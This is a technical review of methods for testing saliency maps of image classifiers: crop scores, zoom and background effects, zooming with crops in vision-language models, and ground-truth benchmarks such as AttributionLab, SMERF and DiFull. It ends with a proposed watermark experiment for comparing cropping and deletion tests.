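Taesiri and colleagues produced their 324 versions by resizing each photograph to 36 scales and taking nine crops at each scale, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid. Some versions zoom in, and others zoom out by adding a black border. An image counts as correct if the classifier labels at least one version correctly. "Best of 36" uses the 36 zooms that matter most.

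| Classifier | Standard crop (%) | Best of 36 (%) | Best of 324 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 85.19 | 90.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 94.46 | 96.78 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 95.05 | 97.19 |
| Random labels | – | 3.60 | 32.40 |

With the best zoom, AlexNet, a network from 2012, classifies more images correctly than ResNet-50 does with standard framing. The best-zoom figures are upper bounds, because choosing the best zoom requires the correct label. Random labelling is also an easy baseline to beat. A classifier whose top two candidates are "husky" and "malamute" needs only a few attempts to produce both labels, whereas random guessing among 1,000 classes needs hundreds. The 36-zoom column is more convincing, because random labels succeed on only 3.6 per cent of images with that many attempts.

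A few badly misclassified images can shift an average crop score, so correcting them can improve a method's result considerably. Some of that improvement may come from enlargement, which any box of the same size would have provided.

Position matters too, because the crop test puts the marked region in the middle of the frame. None of these experiments moves an object while holding its size and surroundings fixed, but Taesiri and colleagues measured which parts of the image produce useful crops by computing the best-zoom accuracy separately for each of the nine positions. On ImageNet, the centre was only slightly better than the rest. The gap between the centre and the worst position was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers had mislabelled, and about 23 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs have controlled viewpoints and backgrounds.

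Enlarging the ImageNet-A photographs and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09 to 14.58 per cent. Part of this rise is probably a selection effect, because the collection consists of photographs that classifiers got wrong under standard framing, and almost any new framing would correct some of those mistakes. Selection cannot explain the gap in accuracy between crop positions as easily, because all nine are new framings of the same photographs.

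In this experiment, a position succeeds if any of roughly 25 zooms works, and a zoomed-out version centred on a corner cell still shows most of the photograph. A tight box in the corner, which a poor attribution map might produce, is tested without those wider views. This difference could explain why the gap on ImageNet is small here even though the centre box did well there in earlier crop tests.

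Zoom also affects classifiers differently. Zooming to the centre improved every network trained on ImageNet but did not improve CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background and does poorly on tightly cropped objects. The same box could therefore get a good crop score with ResNet-50 and a poor one with CLIP, even if both relied equally on the object.

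### Losing the background

Removing an object's surroundings can lower the class probability by taking away evidence or raise it by taking away distractions. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied both effects with photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the new background came from the same class, and 76.3 per cent when it came from a random class. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, this drop in accuracy ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 percentage points.

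Networks trained on the nine classes alone relied on the background more than ordinary ImageNet classifiers did in the other tests. For about 35 per cent of the test images, they needed the background to get the label right. This share would probably be lower for the ImageNet classifiers.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They separated objects from backgrounds with detailed outlines and used an inpainting model to fill the gap each object left.

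| Change to the image | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Object on black, white or noise | Falls by about 12 to 16 points |
| Background only, object inpainted | 13.3 per cent correct on average (six models) |
| Background changed from most to least related | Falls by about 9 to 19 points |

The models classified 13.3 per cent of background-only images correctly, well above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, so the background often narrows the choice even when it does not determine the label.

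The loss of 12 to 16 points overstates the effect of cropping out background, because a rectangle around an object still contains some background and an object on plain black is an unfamiliar image. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest how much such editing can lower accuracy. Their ResNet-50 scored 96.2 per cent on intact photographs. Pasting objects onto another background of the same class lowered that by 13.9 points, more than twice the further loss from using a background of a random class.

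The crop test can be right to penalise a map for omitting useful background. If a classifier relied on snow to recognise a polar bear, cropping out the snow should lower the class probability. Misleading surroundings are a bigger problem, because any box that excludes them raises the class probability. A map can therefore gain credit for leaving out evidence against the class, even if it identifies the evidence for the class poorly.

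No single correction for lost background would work for every photograph. Bersch and colleagues found that most backgrounds harmed recognition more the less related they were to the object, but a smaller group, mostly human-made settings, had the reverse effect. Cropping could therefore help the classifier with one photograph and hurt it with another, even if the saliency maps marked the object equally well in both.

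### Zooming in vision-language models

Some recent systems use an attribution map to choose a crop, then give the crop to the model to improve its answer. This is close to a crop-and-resize test, but it measures accuracy instead of the crop score. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested this approach in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) on models that answer written questions about images. Unlike the 2017 test, their method gives the model the whole image along with the enlarged crop, so the model keeps the context.

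They first cropped around human-drawn boxes in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They used square crops to avoid severe distortion. The table gives accuracy by the size of the box that holds the answer.

| Box's share of the image | LLaVA-1.5, whole image (%) | LLaVA-1.5, with crop (%) | GPT-4o, whole image (%) | GPT-4o, with crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 39.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 75.6 |
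| 0.5% to 5% | 47.7 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| 5% or more | 50.7 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

The gain shrinks as the text gets larger, as expected if cropping helps by making small details legible. In one of the paper's examples, the model BLIP-2 reads "moma" as "ama" until the image is enlarged around the word.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the human boxes with boxes drawn from the model's own maps. One map, relative attention, divides the model's attention to each region when answering the question by its attention when describing the image in general. Another weights attention by its gradient, and a third uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each map, the method slides windows of several sizes across the image and picks one where the sum of the map's values is high and drops sharply when the window moves. They also compared crops chosen with separate models: SAM (which segments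 images), YOLO (which detects objects), and CLIP.

| Source of the crop | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.06 | 45.71 |
| Relative attention | 55.17 | 45.44 |
| Pixel gradient | 51.67 | 42.23 |
| SAM | 49.42 | 39.23 |
| CLIP | 48.55 | 39.61 |
| YOLO | 48.84 | 36.49 |
| No crop | 47.80 | 33.48 |

The source of the crop clearly matters, since with LLaVA-1.5 the two attention maps add 7 to 8 points and the three separate models add less than 2. But the accuracies alone do not show whether the attention maps chose better places or better window sizes. Which of the two attention maps scores higher also depends on the task. On V*, a set of questions about small details in very large images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.30 per cent with relative attention and 57.07 with gradient-weighted attention.

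More fundamentally, these gains are hard to treat as evidence of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues found that the models paid about as much extra attention to the right region when their answers were wrong as when they were right. If a crop then corrects a wrong answer, it has supplied detail that the model could not use before. The correction shows that the map found useful information, but not what led the model to its original answer.

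The more recent *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the map had almost no effect. Its system searches a collection for the photograph that matches a sentence. It compares the sentence with each whole photograph and with five crops of it, then combines the similarity for the whole photograph with the highest similarity for a crop. In the main test, each sentence names one small object in a cluttered scene. The table gives the share of sentences for which the right photograph ranked first in the test based on COCO photographs.

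| Crops added to the whole image | Right photograph first (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.29 |
| Five at random positions | 51.06 |
| Five at peaks of attention | 51.40 |
| Nine in a regular grid | 51.96 |
| Five fixed: centre and corners | 52.36 |

Attention crops gained 1.11 points, and random crops gained 0.77. The difference of 0.34 points is about 28 of 8,231 sentences. Fixed crops, which ignore the image's content, did better than both.

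Alquwayfili and colleagues also replaced the central fixed crop with one placed by a saliency map, which they took from four different sources. Across four test collections, the choice of source changed the result by at most 0.42 points. On the COCO-based test, results with the saliency maps ranged from 52.02 to 52.44, compared with 52.36 for the fixed crops.

The four maps may still differ in quality, because the map affects only the position of the fifth crop. The other four are corner crops, each spanning 60 per cent of the photograph's width and height, so an object up to a fifth as wide and as high as the photograph always fits entirely inside at least one of them. The median named object's box covers only 0.65 per cent of the photograph, so a corner crop usually contains the object wherever the fifth crop is placed.

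The two papers are therefore compatible. Placement should matter more when a system adds one crop than when it adds five overlapping ones. In either case, an improvement over the uncropped image shows only that cropping helped. To show that one map is better than another, an experiment must compare their crops under the same conditions and include a baseline that separates the map's effect from the effect of enlargement.

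### Controls for a crop test

A centre box is the first control a crop test needs. The 2017 centre box always covered half the image, so it differed from a method's crop in area as well as position. A better control gives the centre box the same width and height as the map's own box on each image. The area terms in the crop score then cancel, leaving

s(map) − s(centre) = log(p(centre) / p(map)).

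A negative difference means that the crop selected using the map is more recognisable than the centre crop. Both crops are enlarged and stretched by the same amount, so neither enlargement nor stretching alone can account for the difference.

The second control is a box of the same shape at a random position. It estimates how well a crop of that size does without a saliency map or the photographer's habit of centring the subject. The classifier can assign an extremely low probability to a crop that misses the object, so the test should average several positions per image. Alquwayfili and colleagues used a similar control when they hid the named object in photographs that their crops had moved into first place. The photograph lost first place in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent when they hid a random region of the same size. Without that comparison, they might have attributed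 all 53 per cent to hiding the object.

Researchers should also report area and probability separately. In this made-up example, two maps of one image have equal crop scores.

| Map | Area | Probability | Crop score | Centre box, same size | Random boxes, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The last two columns give class probabilities. The classifier recognises map A's crop easily, but it does almost as well with a centre box of the same size, so the map's advantage is only log(0.80/0.78), or 0.03. Map B has an advantage of 0.92 over its centre box, but the classifier is not confident about its crop. Someone who wants a region that is sufficient on its own would prefer A's crop, but B is stronger evidence that the map highlights something a centre box would miss.

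When the object is in the centre of a photograph, a correct map and the centre box produce nearly the same crop, so the photograph is uninformative in this comparison. ImageNet has many such photographs, and reporting results for off-centre objects separately would keep the centred ones from hiding real differences between methods.

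## Tests in which the correct region is known

Comparing a map's crop with a centre box shows whether the map adds anything, but not whether it marks what the classifier used. The comparison therefore can't settle which test is right when cropping and masking rank two methods differently. Settling that requires a classifier whose evidence the researcher knows in advance, such as a network whose weights the researcher has set by hand.

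### Networks built by hand

Designing the images does not guarantee that we know which regions the network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the centre objects. Anyone who assumed that the network used both objects would have penalised a faithful map for highlighting only the edge object.

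They therefore wrote the weights themselves. In their main version, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the class is the colour with the most pixels. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and applies softmax to the counts. To detect a colour value N, it computes

I(x) = ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N)), where G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

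ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, G(x, i) is 1 when x exceeds i and 0 otherwise, so I(x) is 1 only when x equals N. Adding the results for red, green and blue, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU once more gives 1 only if all three match.

Each pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the class equally. Pixels of the other three colours count against it because softmax compares the counts. Background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues measured precision (the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how strongly the map marks those pixels on average). They combined the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

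| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes if the sign of the attribution is ignored, otherwise fails |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how it divides the image into superpixels |
| Integrated Gradients, sliding patch | Fail with a black reference colour, pass with the true background colour |
| Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbations, IBA | Pass for pixels that support the class |

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) restricts the information that flows through a hidden layer. The methods in the last group passed, but with a concession. They produce smooth maps, so the researchers blurred the truth mask before comparing the maps with it.

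A method's settings affect the result as much as the choice of method does. Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on whether its baseline is black or the true background colour, which has a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel and is hard to tell from black by eye. An ordinary photograph has no true background colour to use as the baseline.

### Insertion and deletion against the truth

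A network with known evidence can also check the tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by F1 score, then by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, all with a black fill. They used two networks. The first reacts unpredictably to any colour outside its design, including black, which imitates a trained network's response to unfamiliar images. The second is meant to ignore such colours. The paper reports these rank correlations with the F1 ranking:

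| Reaction to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that masking tests are unreliable when masking produces unfamiliar images. However, the correlations it reports do not match the ranks printed in its appendix. Recalculated from those ranks, they are −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first network and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the second.

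The ranks behind the recalculated values do not strengthen the conclusion, though the values themselves seem to. Deletion ranks the eight methods identically on both networks, so its rise from −0.19 to 0.67 comes entirely from a change in the F1 ranking. According to the captions, the F1 ranking for the first network used only the pixels that support the class, while the ranking for the second used all relevant pixels. In the insertion ranking, DeepSHAP moves from last place to first, and the order of the other seven methods differs by one swap. The appendix also labels the second network as free of the unpredictable reaction but describes it as still susceptible to it.

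The experiment shows that insertion and deletion can disagree with a known answer, even on a network that only counts colours, but it doesn't establish that the unfamiliar fill is the cause.

Agreement was much better for a simpler network, which counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Over eleven maps, the correlations with the F1 ranking were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n. But removing 30 white pixels leaves this network's output unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the tests to change one pixel at a time and count the steps at which the output changed. These are exactly the steps that affect a white pixel. The adapted insertion and deletion tests therefore measure how early a map ranks the white pixels, and ranking them early is almost the definition of a correct map here.

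### Training a network to use chosen objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, kept ordinary training but controlled which objects could predict the label. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images 64 pixels wide that contain up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 pixels wide) and a small box (4 pixels wide). Each rule assigns a class to each of the twelve combinations of objects. Under one rule, the class is 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, the large box decides the class when the small box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise.

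The researchers trained a small convolutional network and tested it on new images of every combination. Since some combinations differ in only one object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects the network depends on. It doesn't show which part of an object the network uses, so a map that marks only the corners of a box could be more faithful than one that marks the whole box. The absence of an object can also affect the class, but the truth mask can't show this because an absent object has no pixels to mark.

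One study tested ten saliency methods, some in several versions, on networks that followed seven different classification rules. A map succeeds if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. Under the two simple rules, where one object decides the class, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient method, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop did not. Adding irrelevant objects made the maps worse, although the network's rule had not changed. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects under both simple rules.

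The other five rules involve several objects, and every method did worse on them. Only one version of LRP succeeded for every combination, and only under the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, marked almost every object in the sample images whatever the rule. Under one rule, most methods succeeded on a group of images in which the letter decided the class, but all of them failed on two groups in which the boxes decided it. This would happen if the maps favoured the letter regardless of its role.

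Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to distrust saliency maps when a classifier combines evidence from several places. They scored the maps only against the ground-truth masks, so the results are not a direct test of masking or cropping.

### Cutting the connections in an image grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, started with networks trained on ImageNet. They scored maps on grids of four photographs, much as Fresz and colleagues measured precision, but only one photograph in each grid belonged to the class being explained, so a uniform map scores 0.25. In the plain version of this test, a low score doesn't prove a map wrong, because a dog in one cell may have features that raise the network's score for a different breed shown in another.

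Their stricter test, DiFull, removes this possibility by passing each photograph through the network separately and connecting each output to only one photograph. The other three cannot affect that output, so any attribution to them must be wrong. To make errors more likely, they placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners.

Grad-CAM wrongly marked the disconnected corner because it gives each feature map a single weight, and so marks the class's features wherever they occur. RISE did poorly in all the grid tests. It gives the same credit to all pixels that share a random mask. The researchers used only 1,000 masks per map, far fewer than Petsiuk and colleagues did, so some of the noise may come from the smaller sample.

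Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on DiFull. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the gradient is exactly zero for a disconnected photograph, so a map could have random values inside the correct cell and still pass.

The grids also explain some of the large differences between methods. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last feature maps, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the final feature maps, the two methods localised about equally well on the plain grid. Grad-CAM localised poorly when applied to the pixels, and Integrated Gradients spread its attribution almost evenly over the four cells.

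Blurring had a similar effect. On the network VGG19, Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels and then smoothed with a 257-pixel-wide window did better than Grad-CAM at its usual layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across images rose from 0.3 to 0.78. But the window is wider than a 224-pixel grid cell, and the test measures only which quarter of the image a map marks, so a map can lose all the detail within a cell without scoring lower.

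Insertion tends to rank Grad-CAM well above Integrated Gradients, while deletion often does the opposite. The grid results suggest that part of this contrast comes from the layer at which people usually apply each method and how smooth the resulting maps are. A fair comparison of cropping with masking would therefore test each method at several layers, since a coarser map changes both the crop box and the order in which masking removes pixels.

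### Whether artificial cases carry over

A colour counter or a network trained on white boxes may not resemble an image classifier, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones. They argue that if someone claims a method is faithful for all networks of some kind, one such network on which it fails refutes the claim, though passing the test doesn't prove it. They also used a conventional architecture, and one of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, roughly half as many as a small standard network.

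The reply is logically sound, but most users need only a method that works on their own network, and a failure elsewhere matters to them only if its cause also exists in that network. Some features of the hand-built network are peculiar. The function I(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x approaches N and falls back to 0 by N + 1, so a detected colour is exactly at a sharp peak. The slope there is undefined, and the value a gradient method receives depends on the software's convention.

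Kim and colleagues reply instead that their results are a rough upper limit on how well the methods would do in practice, because the images are so simple. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods' worst results fell further, even for the simple rules. The drop in accuracy from simple to complex rules also appeared with two larger networks. This is better evidence of a general problem than results from a single artificial network would be, though it supports the finding that maps get worse more than it supports any particular ranking of methods.

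Rao and colleagues used the networks closest to ordinary ones. They also ran an even more natural version, in which the cells are only partly disconnected, and got similar results.

### Ordinary classifiers and approximate answers

Two experiments from 2026 don't use artificial networks, but the correct answer in them is less certain. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that flags AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They explained its output on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. For each map, they measured how well it overlapped the edited region and how much more the classifier's score fell when they blurred the area it marked than when they blurred the area marked by a random map. Higher is better in both columns.

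| Map | Advantage over random on deletion | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.138 |
| Centre baseline | 0.037 | 0.462 |
| Random map | 0 | 0.170 |

The centre baseline is a fixed blob in the middle of the image and does not depend on the classifier. It would still have ranked second on overlap, almost equal to the best method. It did not rank second on deletion, where its advantage has a confidence interval of −0.055 to 0.098, which includes zero. On 60 fully generated images it did worse than the random map.

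The two measures agree moderately across the attribution methods, with a Spearman's rho of 0.65 for the 14 of 15 methods that gave usable maps on nearly all the images. Twelve of the 15 beat the random map on deletion, and the three that didn't are related to Grad-CAM.

Deletion also has weaknesses here. On an earlier version of the classifier, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one. With that classifier, changing the fill from blur to the average colour turned one family of methods' advantage into a disadvantage. The edited region is also an imperfect ground truth. For one of the three editing tools, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the requested region. The final classifier flagged only 75 of the 200 photographs, so it may not have used the edit at all in many of them.

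In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to mark the regions that give a photograph its type of composition, which could be "symmetric", "diagonal" or one of seven others. They then replaced different regions with the image's average colour and measured how much a classifier's score for that type fell. Dice overlap is twice the area two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas.

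| Region replaced | Fall in score | Dice overlap with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 4.08 | 0.41 |
| Mask from a trained segmentation network | 2.80 | 0.60 |
| Experts' mask | 2.03 | 1.00 |
| Three candidates typical of the class | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| Three candidates closest to the experts' mask | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Random region as large as the experts' | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Replacing the whole image lowers the score most, but this does not show where the evidence is. The candidates typical of the class lower the score more than those closest to the experts' mask. About half of the typical candidates' area lies outside that mask, compared with 7 per cent for the closest candidates. Some of that extra area may contain evidence the experts overlooked, but removing more of an image is likely to lower the score anyway.

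This bias affects tests that delete one fixed mask per map. An ordinary deletion curve avoids it by removing the same number of pixels for every map at each step. The simplest correction is to compare each mask with a random region of the same size, which Dadras and colleagues do for the experts' mask but not for the others. The crop score has the opposite tendency because it penalises large regions.

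### A planted cue for the crop score

None of these experiments includes the crop score, but a similar design could test it. The experiment below is a proposal, and its numbers are calculated predictions. It builds on a known technique. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022) modifies data sets so that the correct attribution is known, and Schinagl and colleagues planted a white circle in photographs of sunglasses.

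The hand-built colour counter would be a poor choice for cropping, because enlarging a crop usually blends neighbouring pixels into colours the network wasn't built to count. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs with added watermarks would work better. The researcher assigns the photographs to two classes at random, so that the objects cannot predict the class, and adds a watermark 24 pixels wide to every photograph in the first class, in a corner away from the object. On new photographs, the trained classifier can then do better than chance only by using the watermark. Removing the watermark, or adding it to a photograph from the second class, should change the predicted class.

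The classifier would have to be trained on watermarks of many sizes. Cropping tightly around the watermark and resizing the crop enlarges it more than nine times, and a classifier that had seen only small watermarks might not recognise it. The test would then penalise a correct map.

Suppose the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.99 when the watermark is visible and 0.01 when it isn't. The image is 224 pixels wide, the object fills a central box 120 pixels wide, and the watermark is 8 pixels from the top and left edges. For deletion, suppose that the fill itself doesn't affect the classifier, that unmarked pixels are deleted in random order, and that the watermark stops affecting the classifier once half of it is deleted. Lower scores are better for both cropping and deletion.

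| What the map marks | Crop score | Deletion score | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | −2.99 | 0.02 | Fails |
| Object | 3.36 | 0.64 | Succeeds |
| Both | −0.61 | 0.02 to 0.30 | Succeeds |

Cropping and deletion should both rank the correct map first, while localisation should give it a low score. If a map highlights both the watermark and the object, its deletion score depends on whether it ranks the watermark higher, but its crop score does not.

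Two watermarks in opposite corners would explain why cropping and deletion disagree, whereas a single watermark would only confirm that they can detect an unfaithful map. In one version of the test, either watermark is enough to put a photograph in the first class. In the other, photographs in the first class must have both, and those in the second class have only one. A correct map marks both watermarks in either version.

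| Rule | Map | Crop score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | One watermark | −2.99 | 0.51 |
| Either is enough | Both watermarks | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Both needed | One watermark | 1.61 | 0.02 |
| Both needed | Both watermarks | −0.14 | 0.02 |

If either watermark is enough, cropping should wrongly rank the incomplete map higher, while deletion should rank the complete one higher, as in the example of the two seals. If the classifier needs both, cropping should rank the complete map higher, but deletion gives the two maps nearly the same score, because removing one watermark already changes the class. Insertion should also rank the complete map higher in this case, because the probability can't recover until the second watermark returns.

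The researcher would have to cover each watermark in turn to check that the classifier follows the intended rule. If the watermarks are identical, the classifier may have learnt to look in only one corner, and a map that highlights only the watermark there would then be correct. The deletion test should use several fills, in case a black or blurred patch resembles a watermark.

A watermark 24 pixels wide is also too small. It covers much less than the crop score's area floor, so a map could mark four times the correct area without a worse score. A watermark at least 51 pixels wide would avoid this. The researcher could then run real attribution methods on the classifier, rank them by the share of attribution that falls on the watermarks, and correlate that ranking with those from cropping, deletion and insertion.
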